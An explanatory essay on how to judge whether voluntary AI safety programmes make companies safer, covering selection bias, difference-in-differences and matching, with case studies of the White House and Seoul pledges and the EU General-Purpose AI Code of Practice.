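# Do voluntary AI safety programmes make organisations safer, or do careful organisations join them?

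## Why safer participants do not prove that a programme works

A voluntary programme is one that an organisation may join or decline without legal penalty. Much of the world's AI policy takes this form. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists among the main examples the commitments that the White House secured from AI companies in 2023, a G7 code of conduct, a Canadian code for generative AI, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit. Many companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions they intend to apply as their models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one. Other programmes allow outsiders to examine models. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do pre-release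 testing, in which they examine a model before its release, by agreement with its developer. Some developers open their models to independent researchers or pay people who report flaws. Some programmes also promise audits. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for an independent external auditor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

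Organisations that join voluntary AI safety programmes often look safer than eligible organisations that do not. The programme may be the reason, if it teaches participants better methods or holds them to promises they would otherwise not keep. But the same gap would appear if the programme had no effect and careful organisations were more likely to join. A company that already tests its models can promise to test them without changing what it does, and it gets public credit for the promise. Harrison warns in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that participants in voluntary programmes may simply be the firms that would have behaved well anyway.

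Careless organisations have reasons to join too. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) lists motives that researchers have proposed for joining environmental programmes. Some firms hope to cut costs or please customers and investors, while others want to delay regulation or cover up behaviour that has drawn bad publicity. A firm with a poor record has the most to gain from a certificate of good conduct, and it can get one with little effort if the organisers neither screen applicants nor expel members.

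Selection refers to differences between participants and non-participants that would exist without the programme. It is called adverse selection when less careful organisations are more likely to join, which makes a programme look worse than it is. The direction of selection depends partly on what the programme offers. Harrison recounts a dispute over the energy-conservation programmes of the 1970s. Some analysts held that the people and firms who joined had the lowest compliance costs, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefits. Another analyst, Keating, replied that those who joined had the most to gain, and that without the programme they would have done less than those who stayed out. Harrison thinks Keating's point fits programmes that pay subsidies, especially where those who have already made the investment cannot claim. Where the reward is recognition, organisations that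 have already made the investment can join and are the most likely to do so. Most AI pledges offer recognition, so a simple comparison seems more likely to overstate their benefits than to understate them. The direction is less clear for pre-release testing, because expert help from a government is somewhat like a subsidy.

A programme may also help organisations that never joined. Lyon and Maxwell (2007) point out in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* that useful information spreads beyond participants. If a programme promotes a cheap way to cut pollution, non-participants will hear of it, and after the early phases even a successful programme may show no detectable difference between the two groups. A threat of regulation can have a similar effect. If all firms fear a new law if the voluntary programme fails, they all have a reason to improve, whether or not they joined. The size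 of the gap between participants and non-participants is therefore weak evidence of whether a programme works.

### The counterfactual

To choose between these explanations, an evaluator needs to know how participants would have fared had they not joined. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, treats this as a missing-data problem. Each organisation has one potential outcome if it joins and another if it does not, but only one of them occurs, so the evaluator has to predict the other. The effect on participants is the average difference between their actual and counterfactual outcomes.

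Let P₁ be participants' average outcome, P₀ the average they would have had without joining, and N₀ the average among non-participants. Adding and subtracting P₀ splits the observed gap in two:

P₁ − N₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₀ − N₀)

observed gap = effect on participants + selection

Suppose participants have 4 serious incidents a year on average and non-participants have 10. The gap is −6, and the organisers could truthfully advertise that participants have 60% fewer incidents. But if participants would have averaged 5 incidents without joining, the programme's effect is 4 − 5 = −1, or one incident prevented a year per participant. The remaining 5 − 10 = −5 is selection, the difference that would have existed without the programme.

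Other counterfactuals fit the same two averages equally well (all figures are invented):

| Participants' incidents had they not joined | Effect on participants | Selection | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −10 | +4 | −6 |
| 10 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| 4 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | +1 | −7 | −6 |

With a counterfactual of 14, riskier organisations are the ones joining (adverse selection), and the programme's benefit is larger than the gap between participants and non-participants. With a counterfactual of 3, the programme does harm, perhaps because participants take less care once joining has given them a good reputation. A bigger sample would make the 4 and the 10 more precise, but it would not show which row is true.

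Programme organisers like to compare participants with their own past, which is the easiest stand-in for the counterfactual. If participants had 7 incidents last year and 4 this year, they have improved by 3 by this measure. Harrison calls change since a reference year the simplest standard of evaluation, but asks instead for a "business-as-usual" baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. Such a baseline is needed because prices, customers and other laws also change what firms do. A harder question is how the programme compares with an alternative such as regulation. A programme that prevents one incident is an improvement on having no programme, even if a law would have prevented three.

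Stuart also distinguishes the effect on participants from the average effect on participants and non-participants together. If organisations join because they expect to benefit, an effect of −1 on those who joined is weak evidence of what would happen if the rest were persuaded or forced to join.

### Difference-in-differences

Past records become much more useful when they exist for both groups. Difference-in-differences takes the change in participants' outcomes and subtracts the change in non-participants' outcomes over the same period:

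estimate = (participants after − participants before) − (non-participants after − non-participants before)

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as arguably the most popular research design for situations in which nobody has run a randomised experiment. It needs only four averages. Keep the invented figures for this year and add last year's, from before the programme began:

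| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Non-participants | 12 | 10 | −2 |

Incidents fell by 3 among participants and by 2 among non-participants, so the estimated effect is −3 − (−2) = −1. This assumes that participants' incidents would also have fallen by 2 without the programme, from 7 to 5. Participants already had 5 fewer incidents than non-participants before the programme existed, and the subtraction removes that difference. The method therefore works despite selection, provided that the bias from selection is the same after the programme starts as it was before (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*). In this example, the bias is −5 in both years.

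That condition is the parallel trends assumption. It holds that, without the programme, both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount, and everything rests on it. Suppose that participants were already hiring security engineers when the programme opened, and that their incidents would have fallen by 3 regardless, from 7 to 4. The true effect is then zero. None of the four averages in the table has changed, so the formula still gives −1. Or suppose that participants would have improved by only 1 on their own, to 6. The true effect is −2, and the formula again gives −1. The error is always the difference between the two trends:

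estimate = effect on participants + (participants' change without the programme − non-participants' change without the programme)

No one can check the assumption directly because, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) notes, it concerns how participants would have fared without the programme. Evaluators usually check instead whether the two groups moved together in the years before it began. Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often have too little statistical power to detect a real divergence, and that reporting only the studies that pass can introduce a bias of its own. They discuss another approach, which is to assume that the trends diverge after the programme starts by no more than they ever did before, and then work out which effects remain possible. In the invented example, if the groups' yearly changes had never differed by more than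 half an incident, the effect would lie between −1.5 and −0.5, leaving aside chance variation. If they had once differed by 2, it could lie anywhere from −3 to +1, and the evaluator could not tell whether the programme helped.

Whether parallel trends is believable depends a good deal on why organisations joined. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out what the assumption requires for each kind of reason. If organisations join because of fixed traits, such as a cautious founder, the assumption holds so long as those traits matter equally in both years. It is harder to satisfy if they join in response to recent events. A company that normally has 5 incidents a year might have 8 in a bad year, sign a pledge under the resulting criticism, and return to 5 as it would have done anyway. If non-participants stay at 10 throughout, difference-in-differences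 would estimate that the pledge prevented 3 incidents, when it prevented none. When organisations join in this way, the estimate is right only if bad years persist, so that this year's departure from the average is the best forecast of next year's.

Ghanem and colleagues also consider what an evaluator must assume if organisations might join for any reason, including knowledge of what is coming. Their "no-free-lunch" result is that parallel trends is then a safe assumption only if outcomes without the programme do not change over time, apart from shifts common to everyone. That is hard to believe of AI incidents, which depend on what a company releases in a given year.

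The formula also assumes that the programme has no effect before it starts, an assumption Roth and colleagues call "no anticipation". Suppose participants would have had 8 incidents last year without the programme, but had 7 because they improved their practices while negotiating the pledge. With the same downward trend of 2, they would have had 6 this year without the programme. If they actually had 4, the programme's effect is −2. The formula gives −1, because half of the improvement is already in the "before" figure.

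The estimate also depends on whether the trend is measured in incidents or percentages. Non-participants went from 12 incidents to 10, a fall of 2, or one sixth. If participants would have had the same proportional fall without the programme, they would have gone from 7 to about 5.8, and the estimate becomes roughly −1.8. Trends that are parallel in numbers of incidents will not be parallel in percentages unless the two groups start level or nothing changes over time, so an evaluator needs a reason to choose one, preferably before seeing the results.

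There may also be too few organisations to compare, since only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Roth and colleagues caution that the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty can perform poorly unless there are many participants and many non-participants.

### Matching

Matching addresses selection earlier, when the evaluator chooses which organisations to compare. The evaluator groups each participant with one or more non-participants that resembled it before it joined, then compares outcomes within each group. In the invented example, suppose that every participant already had a dedicated safety team before the programme. Half of the non-participants also had one and average 6 incidents a year, while the other half had none and average 14, which gives the overall non-participant average of 10. Comparing participants only with non-participants that had a safety team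 shrinks the gap from 4 − 10 = −6 to 4 − 6 = −2.

Exact matches quickly become rare as the list of traits grows. Stuart cites a 1947 study that began with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other and found only 23 pairs that matched on six characteristics. The common remedy, introduced in 1983, is to use the propensity score, which is the probability that an organisation joins, given its observed traits. Two organisations with the same score make a reasonable pair even if they differ on particular traits, because the observed traits balance out across many such pairs.

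Matching directly balances only the traits that the evaluator observed. The true effect in the example is −1, and matching on safety teams gave −2. The remaining −1 comes from selection on traits the evaluator did not measure. Perhaps safety teams at participating companies can stop a launch, while teams elsewhere can only advise. Stuart notes that matching on observed traits also balances unobserved ones to the extent that they are correlated. If safety teams with real authority are usually large, matching on size will account for some of the difference in authority. Traits unrelated to anything recorded stay unbalanced. Assigning places by lottery would balance both observed and unobserved traits, apart from chance differences.

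Choosing which traits to match on takes some judgement. Stuart advises including any trait that may affect both joining and the outcome, because leaving out an important one does far more harm than adding a useless one. The exception is anything the programme may have changed. If a pledge works by making companies hire safety staff, then pairing participants with non-participants that have equally large teams today will remove the effect the evaluator wants to measure. So the traits have to be measured as they were before joining. Stuart also recommends choosing the pairs without looking at outcomes, so that no one can pick the comparison that gives a welcome answer.

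Sometimes participants have no similar non-participants to be matched with. If every large developer joins and every small one stays out, no statistical technique can separate the effect of joining from the effect of size. Matching makes this problem obvious, while a regression (a fitted formula that adjusts for size) may hide it by extrapolating from small developers to large ones.

Evaluators often combine matching with difference-in-differences. Griffiths and colleagues explain that they usually match each participant to the most similar non-participants, using traits from before the programme, then apply difference-in-differences to this smaller, more similar group. Matching makes it more plausible that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the programme, and difference-in-differences removes fixed differences that matching missed. Neither method removes the bias from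 a hidden difference that changes over time.

### Spillover, detection and the choice of measure

Both methods use non-participants to estimate what would have happened without the programme. That estimate is wrong if there is spillover, meaning that the programme also affects organisations that did not join. Suppose the non-participants in the table of changes improved from 12 to 10 only because they copied methods the programme had published, and that nobody would have improved without it. The programme then prevented 3 incidents per participant and 2 per non-participant, yet difference-in-differences still gives −1. That figure may be a fair estimate of what an organisation gains by joining when outsiders can also borrow from the programme, but it is much too low as an estimate of the programme's total effect. Spillover can also make the estimated benefit too large. If participants turn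 away risky customers and non-participants take them on, the gap between the two groups widens, although the total risk may be no smaller.

An incident is recorded only if somebody notices it. A detection effect is a change in recorded problems that comes from looking harder rather than from a change in safety. Suppose a company has 10 incidents a year and notices half of them, so it records 5. It joins a programme, incidents fall to 6, and its staff now catch every one. The company now records one more incident than before, although it has become considerably safer. Records can also make an organisation look better than it is. Harrison notes that a factory's reported pollution may fall from one year to the next merely because the factory has changed how it estimates it.

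The remedy is a common outcome measure, which assesses safety in the same way for participants and non-participants and does not change merely because an organisation joins. Voluntary programmes often lack one. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report monitoring results and 47 did not require monitoring at all. AI pledges have had a similar weakness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines commitments, including those from the White House in 2023 and from Seoul, under which AI developers define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results.

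Counting public safety documents would not compare participants fairly with other companies, because pledges often ask participants to publish a safety framework. Participants will therefore have more frameworks, but a company's having one does not mean its models are safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. A test that an outside body runs in the same way on every company's publicly available models would come closer to a common measure, because the tester can buy access to a public model whether or not its developer has signed a pledge.

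## The White House and Seoul pledges: signatories scored without a comparison group

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) at the White House to announce voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. Companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a trained model) and help outsiders report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on their systems' abilities and limits, research risks to society such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and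 climate change.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The government convened companies that it already regarded as leaders, so the signatories were not a cross-section of AI developers. In May 2023, two months before the first signing, it had called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which it considered to be at the forefront of AI.

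The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments secured 16 signatories, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine had already signed at the White House. The others were xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations signed later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, setting out the level of risk it considered intolerable, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

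Some signatories had little left to do when they signed the Seoul pledge, because they had already published safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Anthropic's first dates from September 2023 and OpenAI's from December 2023, while Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul summit. Signing cannot have caused these three to adopt a framework, although they may have acted partly because they expected such a pledge.

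The dates of the other frameworks suggest that the pledge had some effect. Seven of the twelve developers published their first framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the French summit. Careful companies working to their own schedules would be unlikely to finish in the same two weeks. This is fairly good evidence that the deadline changed when companies published, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have published nothing. Signing also did not guarantee a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that had neither signed nor published.

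### How the White House signatories scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is the first comprehensive check on whether companies kept the 2023 pledge. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. For example, a company gets one point if it has a programme to detect insider threats, and another if it offers bounties or prizes to people who report unsafe behaviour. The researchers accepted evidence only from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

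The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. One table in the paper gives Palantir full marks on this commitment, while the text gives it none. Using the table's figure raises the average to 23%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, where the average was 92%, but many got these points only because they make no image or audio models. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

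Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. So did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Forum members averaged 74% and the other signatories 41%. The two groups of early signatories and Forum members are nearly the same companies, as this table, calculated from the scores of Wang and colleagues, makes clear:

| Companies | Signed the pledge | Joined the Forum | Average score |
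|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | July 2023 | July 2023 | 78% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | 67% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Not a member | 37% |
| The eight companies of the second round | September 2023 | Not members | 45% |
| Apple | July 2024 | Not a member | 13% |

The first round of companies signed only about two months before the second, and both had over 15 months before the scoring ended. Even if the pledge gradually improved companies' behaviour, two extra months seems too short to explain the 24-point gap between the rounds. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better, which would be selection. Inflection signed on the same day as the six Forum members but scored below the second-round average, which also suggests selection, though one company is weak evidence.

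The case that the Forum made a difference is stronger. It publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, and its four founders scored higher than Amazon and Meta, which had been members for only seven months. However, the White House had called in the chief executives of the same four companies before the Forum existed, so the founders may have scored highest because they were already ahead. Membership also earns points directly, since one of the 30 indicators is belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. That indicator accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap between members and the other companies.

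Company size does not explain much. Apple and Nvidia, among the largest companies in the world, scored 13% and 50%, while the much smaller Anthropic scored 80%. What a company sells seems to matter more. The July 2023 text lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of the current frontier. Some later signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for them, and a zero on that promise does not show that they were careless.

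Most of the gap therefore seems more likely to come from selection and business model than from an effect of early signing. Sixteen companies are too few to prove this, because early signing, Forum membership and frontier development overlap almost completely. Since all sixteen signed, even fully explaining why some outscored others would not show whether signing changed what any of them did.

### What the scores leave out

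Estimating the pledge's effect on signatories requires knowing what they would have scored without it. If they would have scored 50%, the pledge added 3 points, and if they would have scored 30%, it added 23. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before the signing and none for non-signatories, so their data are consistent with either effect or with no effect at all.

Companies may even have received some points for things they did before they signed. The researchers supplemented their manual search with an automated one that looked for relevant actions since the beginning of 2023. A company could therefore get credit for a practice it adopted in March 2023, four months before anyone signed. For Apple, the search covered almost 19 months before signing and only five months after. This is reasonable for checking whether companies are doing what they promised, but it makes it harder to tell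 whether the promise is the reason they are doing it.

Nine companies signed both pledges. They signed the Seoul pledge seven months before the scoring ended, so any rise in their scores since 2023 could have come from either pledge or from neither.

Adding non-signatories would help, but the scoring method would favour signatories, because it relies on public evidence and only signatories have promised to report publicly. A company gets a zero if the researchers find no adequate public evidence of a practice, even if the company follows it. Only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything about their systems, and companies have a particular reason to keep quiet about security, since describing their defences in detail may help attackers. The 17% for model weights is therefore better read as the share of practices that companies had documented than as the share they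 had in place.

The scoring can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

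Scores for the Seoul signatories have similar limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers scored what each document promises, so a company with good practices but a thin document scores low, and one that makes detailed promises scores high even if it breaks them. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's testing and limits) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

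The choice of measure can also change the ranking. In this assessment, Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. An evaluator could find that a pledge helped or failed depending on which score they used as the outcome.

### What scoring is for, and why a half-kept pledge may matter

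Wang and her colleagues see the scores mainly as a tool for accountability. They used only companies' own documents, partly because this lets companies raise their scores by disclosing more. They recommend that future pledges be specific, fit each company's role in the industry, and allow the public to check compliance. For instance, signatories could publish a report after six months listing what they had done about each commitment. One purpose of such reports, they write, would be to clarify whether the pledge had changed what companies did. To do that, a report would have to separate new practices from old ones, and readers would still have to rely on the company's own account of why it adopted the new ones.

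Stelling and colleagues add that comparing companies shows what is feasible. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Once one developer has hired outside auditors, others will find it harder to argue that it can't be done. Publishing the scores may also push companies to improve if they care about their reputation with regulators and potential employees. If so, the scoring itself has a small effect, and evaluators should not credit the pledge with all of the improvement that follows the first scores.

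A pledge may be worth having even if companies keep only half of it. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that good rules for a new technology are hard to write in advance, and that voluntary commitments let governments see what works before making it compulsory. Aviation safety developed in roughly this way. Commitments can also affect negligence lawsuits, because courts often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution promised by a few firms can become a standard for the whole industry. A public promise also gives voters and governments something specific to complain about when a company breaks it.

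The first argument has some support. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledge a "bridge to government action", and California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million.

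Wildeford also sets out the case against relying on pledges. Companies can withdraw from them with few immediate consequences. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped the commitment in 2025. Competition also gives each company a reason to cut corners, even when all would be better off being careful. In aviation, industry customs took decades to become law, which may be far too slow for AI.

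Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different effects. A new law or a stricter standard of negligence also applies to companies that never signed, so its benefits would not appear in a comparison of signatories with non-signatories, however good the data. A finding that signatories behave no better than others would be strong evidence against the idea that companies keep promises because they made them, but much weaker evidence against the idea that pledges help bring about laws.

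### Promises that change after signing

A company can change its pledge as well as keep or break it. The Seoul signatories wrote their own frameworks and can revise them, and Zhu measured what happens when they do.

Zhu compared consecutive versions of the same developer's framework and recorded whether each commitment in the older version was kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, for example to a separate document. A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is involved, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a test result, but not if it only rewords the commitment. Twelve pairs of versions, from seven developers, yielded 710 commitment instances, including commitments that appear only in the newer version.

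Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the framework. Microsoft had promised an explicit discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one every twelve. Meta had said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level, but now says it may deploy such a model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress to illustrate one of its danger thresholds, and later removed the figure.

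About 43% of the 536 commitments in the older versions became weaker, disappeared or moved. The 75% figure is higher because it leaves out the many commitments that did not change materially. The newer versions also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. These figures cannot show whether a framework became weaker overall, because they count a minor procedural promise the same as a promise not to release a dangerous model. They do show that revisions often loosened specific promises. This pattern does not depend on a single company, since the 75% figure stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out.

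A company may also weaken its text because it understands the risks better, or because it has changed what it publishes rather than what it does. Outsiders could judge this more easily if companies explained each change, so Zhu also checked the developers' own accounts of their revisions, such as changelogs and announcements. Eight revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%) failed the strict standard, which requires that a reader can learn from the account alone that a particular commitment changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the kind of commitment affected, 30% failed. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions, so neither figure includes them.

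Under the strict standard, developers left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Under the lenient standard, the two rates were almost equal. Developers were about as likely to mention the general area of a weakened commitment as of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to say plainly how the weakened commitment had changed.

The 64% is less certain than the 75%. The pooled figure leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published marked-up comparisons showing every edit. An average over all revisions with an account would be somewhat lower. The coding also relied heavily on AI. A Claude model assisted with the first round and Zhu settled the disputed cases, but no second person coded the texts independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed closely with Zhu on which had changed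 and in which direction, but much less on whether the developer had properly announced the change.

### What "signed" means in a comparison

These revisions make a pledge harder to evaluate even with a good comparison group. A comparison is easiest to interpret if signing means the same thing for everyone throughout the study, which is not true of the AI pledges. Google DeepMind had published four versions of its framework by April 2026. An evaluator who marks the company as "signed" from May 2024 onwards would be averaging the effects of four different sets of promises, and the average may be a poor guide to the effect of the latest set.

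Signing also meant different things for different companies from the outset. The first seven White House signatories made commitments about future models more powerful than any then on the market, while the eight that signed in September made commitments about any model more powerful than their own best. A modest new model from Cohere could therefore fall under the pledge when an equally capable one from Inflection would not. The Seoul signatories included both Anthropic, which already had a detailed framework, and Mistral, which had still not published one when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment.

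Measuring compliance instead of safety makes this worse, because a company can improve its compliance by promising less. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 in July and published the final framework, without those thresholds, in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. An evaluator would therefore find that the model had crossed a threshold only by using the February text. That text was only a draft, but a company could also remove thresholds from any framework it is free to edit.

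A partial remedy is to save a dated copy of each text and record which commitments were in force when the company released each model. Version numbers are not enough, because in March 2025 Meta changed the text of its framework without changing the version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, and the replacement covered only those that exceed them.

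With such a record, an evaluator could check whether companies behaved differently under stricter versions of their promises. But companies choose when to revise their promises, so comparing versions has the same selection problem as comparing companies. If a developer loosens a commitment because its next model would break it, riskier models will tend to appear under looser commitments even if the wording doesn't affect how anyone builds them.

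## The EU Code of Practice: comparing signatories with companies that declined

Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the White House pledge had changed anything, partly because they scored only signatories. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows a better comparison, since several large developers declined to sign it and researchers have scored both groups.

The Code accompanies the AI Act, a law that sets duties for every company offering a general-purpose AI model in Europe. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for meeting those duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The first two chapters, Transparency and Copyright, are meant for all developers. Transparency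 includes a form for documenting a model, and Copyright covers policies for respecting EU copyright law. The third chapter, Safety and Security, is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which must address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

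The Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller firms. On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), but it has not signed the other two chapters. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) are not on the Commission's list.

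Companies that decline the Code have the same legal duties as signatories. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the regulator will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Non-signatories have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to receive smaller fines.

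If a signatory had declined to sign, it would therefore still have been bound by the Act and would have had to prove its compliance in some other way. Even an ideal comparison of signatories with companies that declined would estimate only the effect of signing, not the effect of having the Act and the Code instead of neither.

Selection could favour either careful or less careful companies. Lighter supervision appeals most to companies that expect trouble with the regulator, but companies that already keep good records would have less to change if they signed. Companies can also sign individual chapters, as xAI did, so they can choose only the parts they find easy. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so later lists will leave out any that withdrew because they found the Code too demanding.

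### Two comparisons of transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly series, scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used in training or names the outsiders who tested its model before release. The average score was about 41. The eight signatories, including xAI, averaged 11.2 points more than the five non-signatories.

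Wan and colleagues nevertheless think that the Code had so far had minimal impact on transparency, and their timetable supports them. The companies and the researchers prepared the reports behind the scores in May and June 2025, before the Commission had published the Code. Most of the 11.2 points must therefore have existed before anyone could sign, which makes the figure closer to a measurement of selection than to an estimate of the Code's effect. The separation in time is not perfect. Companies saw their initial scores in August and September and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A company that had just signed may have been more forthcoming at that stage. (Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, was also one of the Code's authors.)

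One source of the gap is the way the researchers got their information. Seven companies wrote their own reports and could reveal things that were not public. The researchers wrote the other six from public sources, and these scored about half as much. Five of the eight signatories wrote their own report, but only two of the five non-signatories did. Splitting the published scores by who wrote the report gives this:

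| Who wrote the report | Signatories | Non-signatories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 (average 56.4) | AI21 Labs 66, Meta 31 (average 48.5) | 7.9 |
| The researchers | Anthropic 46, Mistral 18, xAI 14 (average 26.0) | Alibaba and DeepSeek 29 on average, Midjourney 14 (average 24.0) | 2.0 |
| Either | Average 45.0 | Average 33.8 | 11.2 |

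This comparison matches companies on a single trait, which they had settled before the Code appeared. Weighting the two gaps by the number of signatories in each row gives an average gap of 5.7 points, about half the original difference. The remaining gap may reflect other traits. Three of the four companies that sell mainly to businesses signed, and those four disclosed far more than the others, perhaps because business customers want to know what they are building on.

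The gap also depends heavily on single companies. Removing IBM lowers it to 4.1 points, while removing AI21 Labs, the only non-signatory with a high score, raises it to 19.3. Random splits of the same 13 scores into groups of eight and five would produce gaps with a standard deviation of almost 14 points, so a gap of 11.2 could easily arise by chance. Counting xAI as a signatory is also debatable, because the Index measures transparency and xAI did not sign the Transparency chapter. Moving it to the other group raises the gap to 18.9.

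The second comparison comes from researchers at Bundesdruckerei, a company in Berlin, who built a benchmark to help German public bodies choose AI models. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions, each worth up to two points. Most of the questions come from the form in the Code's Transparency chapter. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 out of 42 and models from non-signatories 26.3, a difference the researchers call marginal.

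The signatories' marginal lead comes from one of the 21 questions, which gives developers two points if they have signed the Code and none if they haven't. Without that question, the signatories' average falls to 25.6, which is 0.7 points below the non-signatories' average.

The remaining differences seem to reflect business models. Signatories scored higher on describing how customers may use a model, with 63% of the available points against 47%. Non-signatories scored higher on training data (51% against 45%) and on computing and energy (17% against 6%). Dalerci and colleagues point out that the signatories in their sample mostly sell access to models and need usage policies for their customers. The non-signatories include more research laboratories and others who publish a model's weights, which tends to involve documenting how it works. Neither practice has much to do with the Code, and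 many of the models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, came out in 2024, before the Code existed.

The 39 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests. All 18 models from signatories come from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the comparison includes only four decisions to sign.

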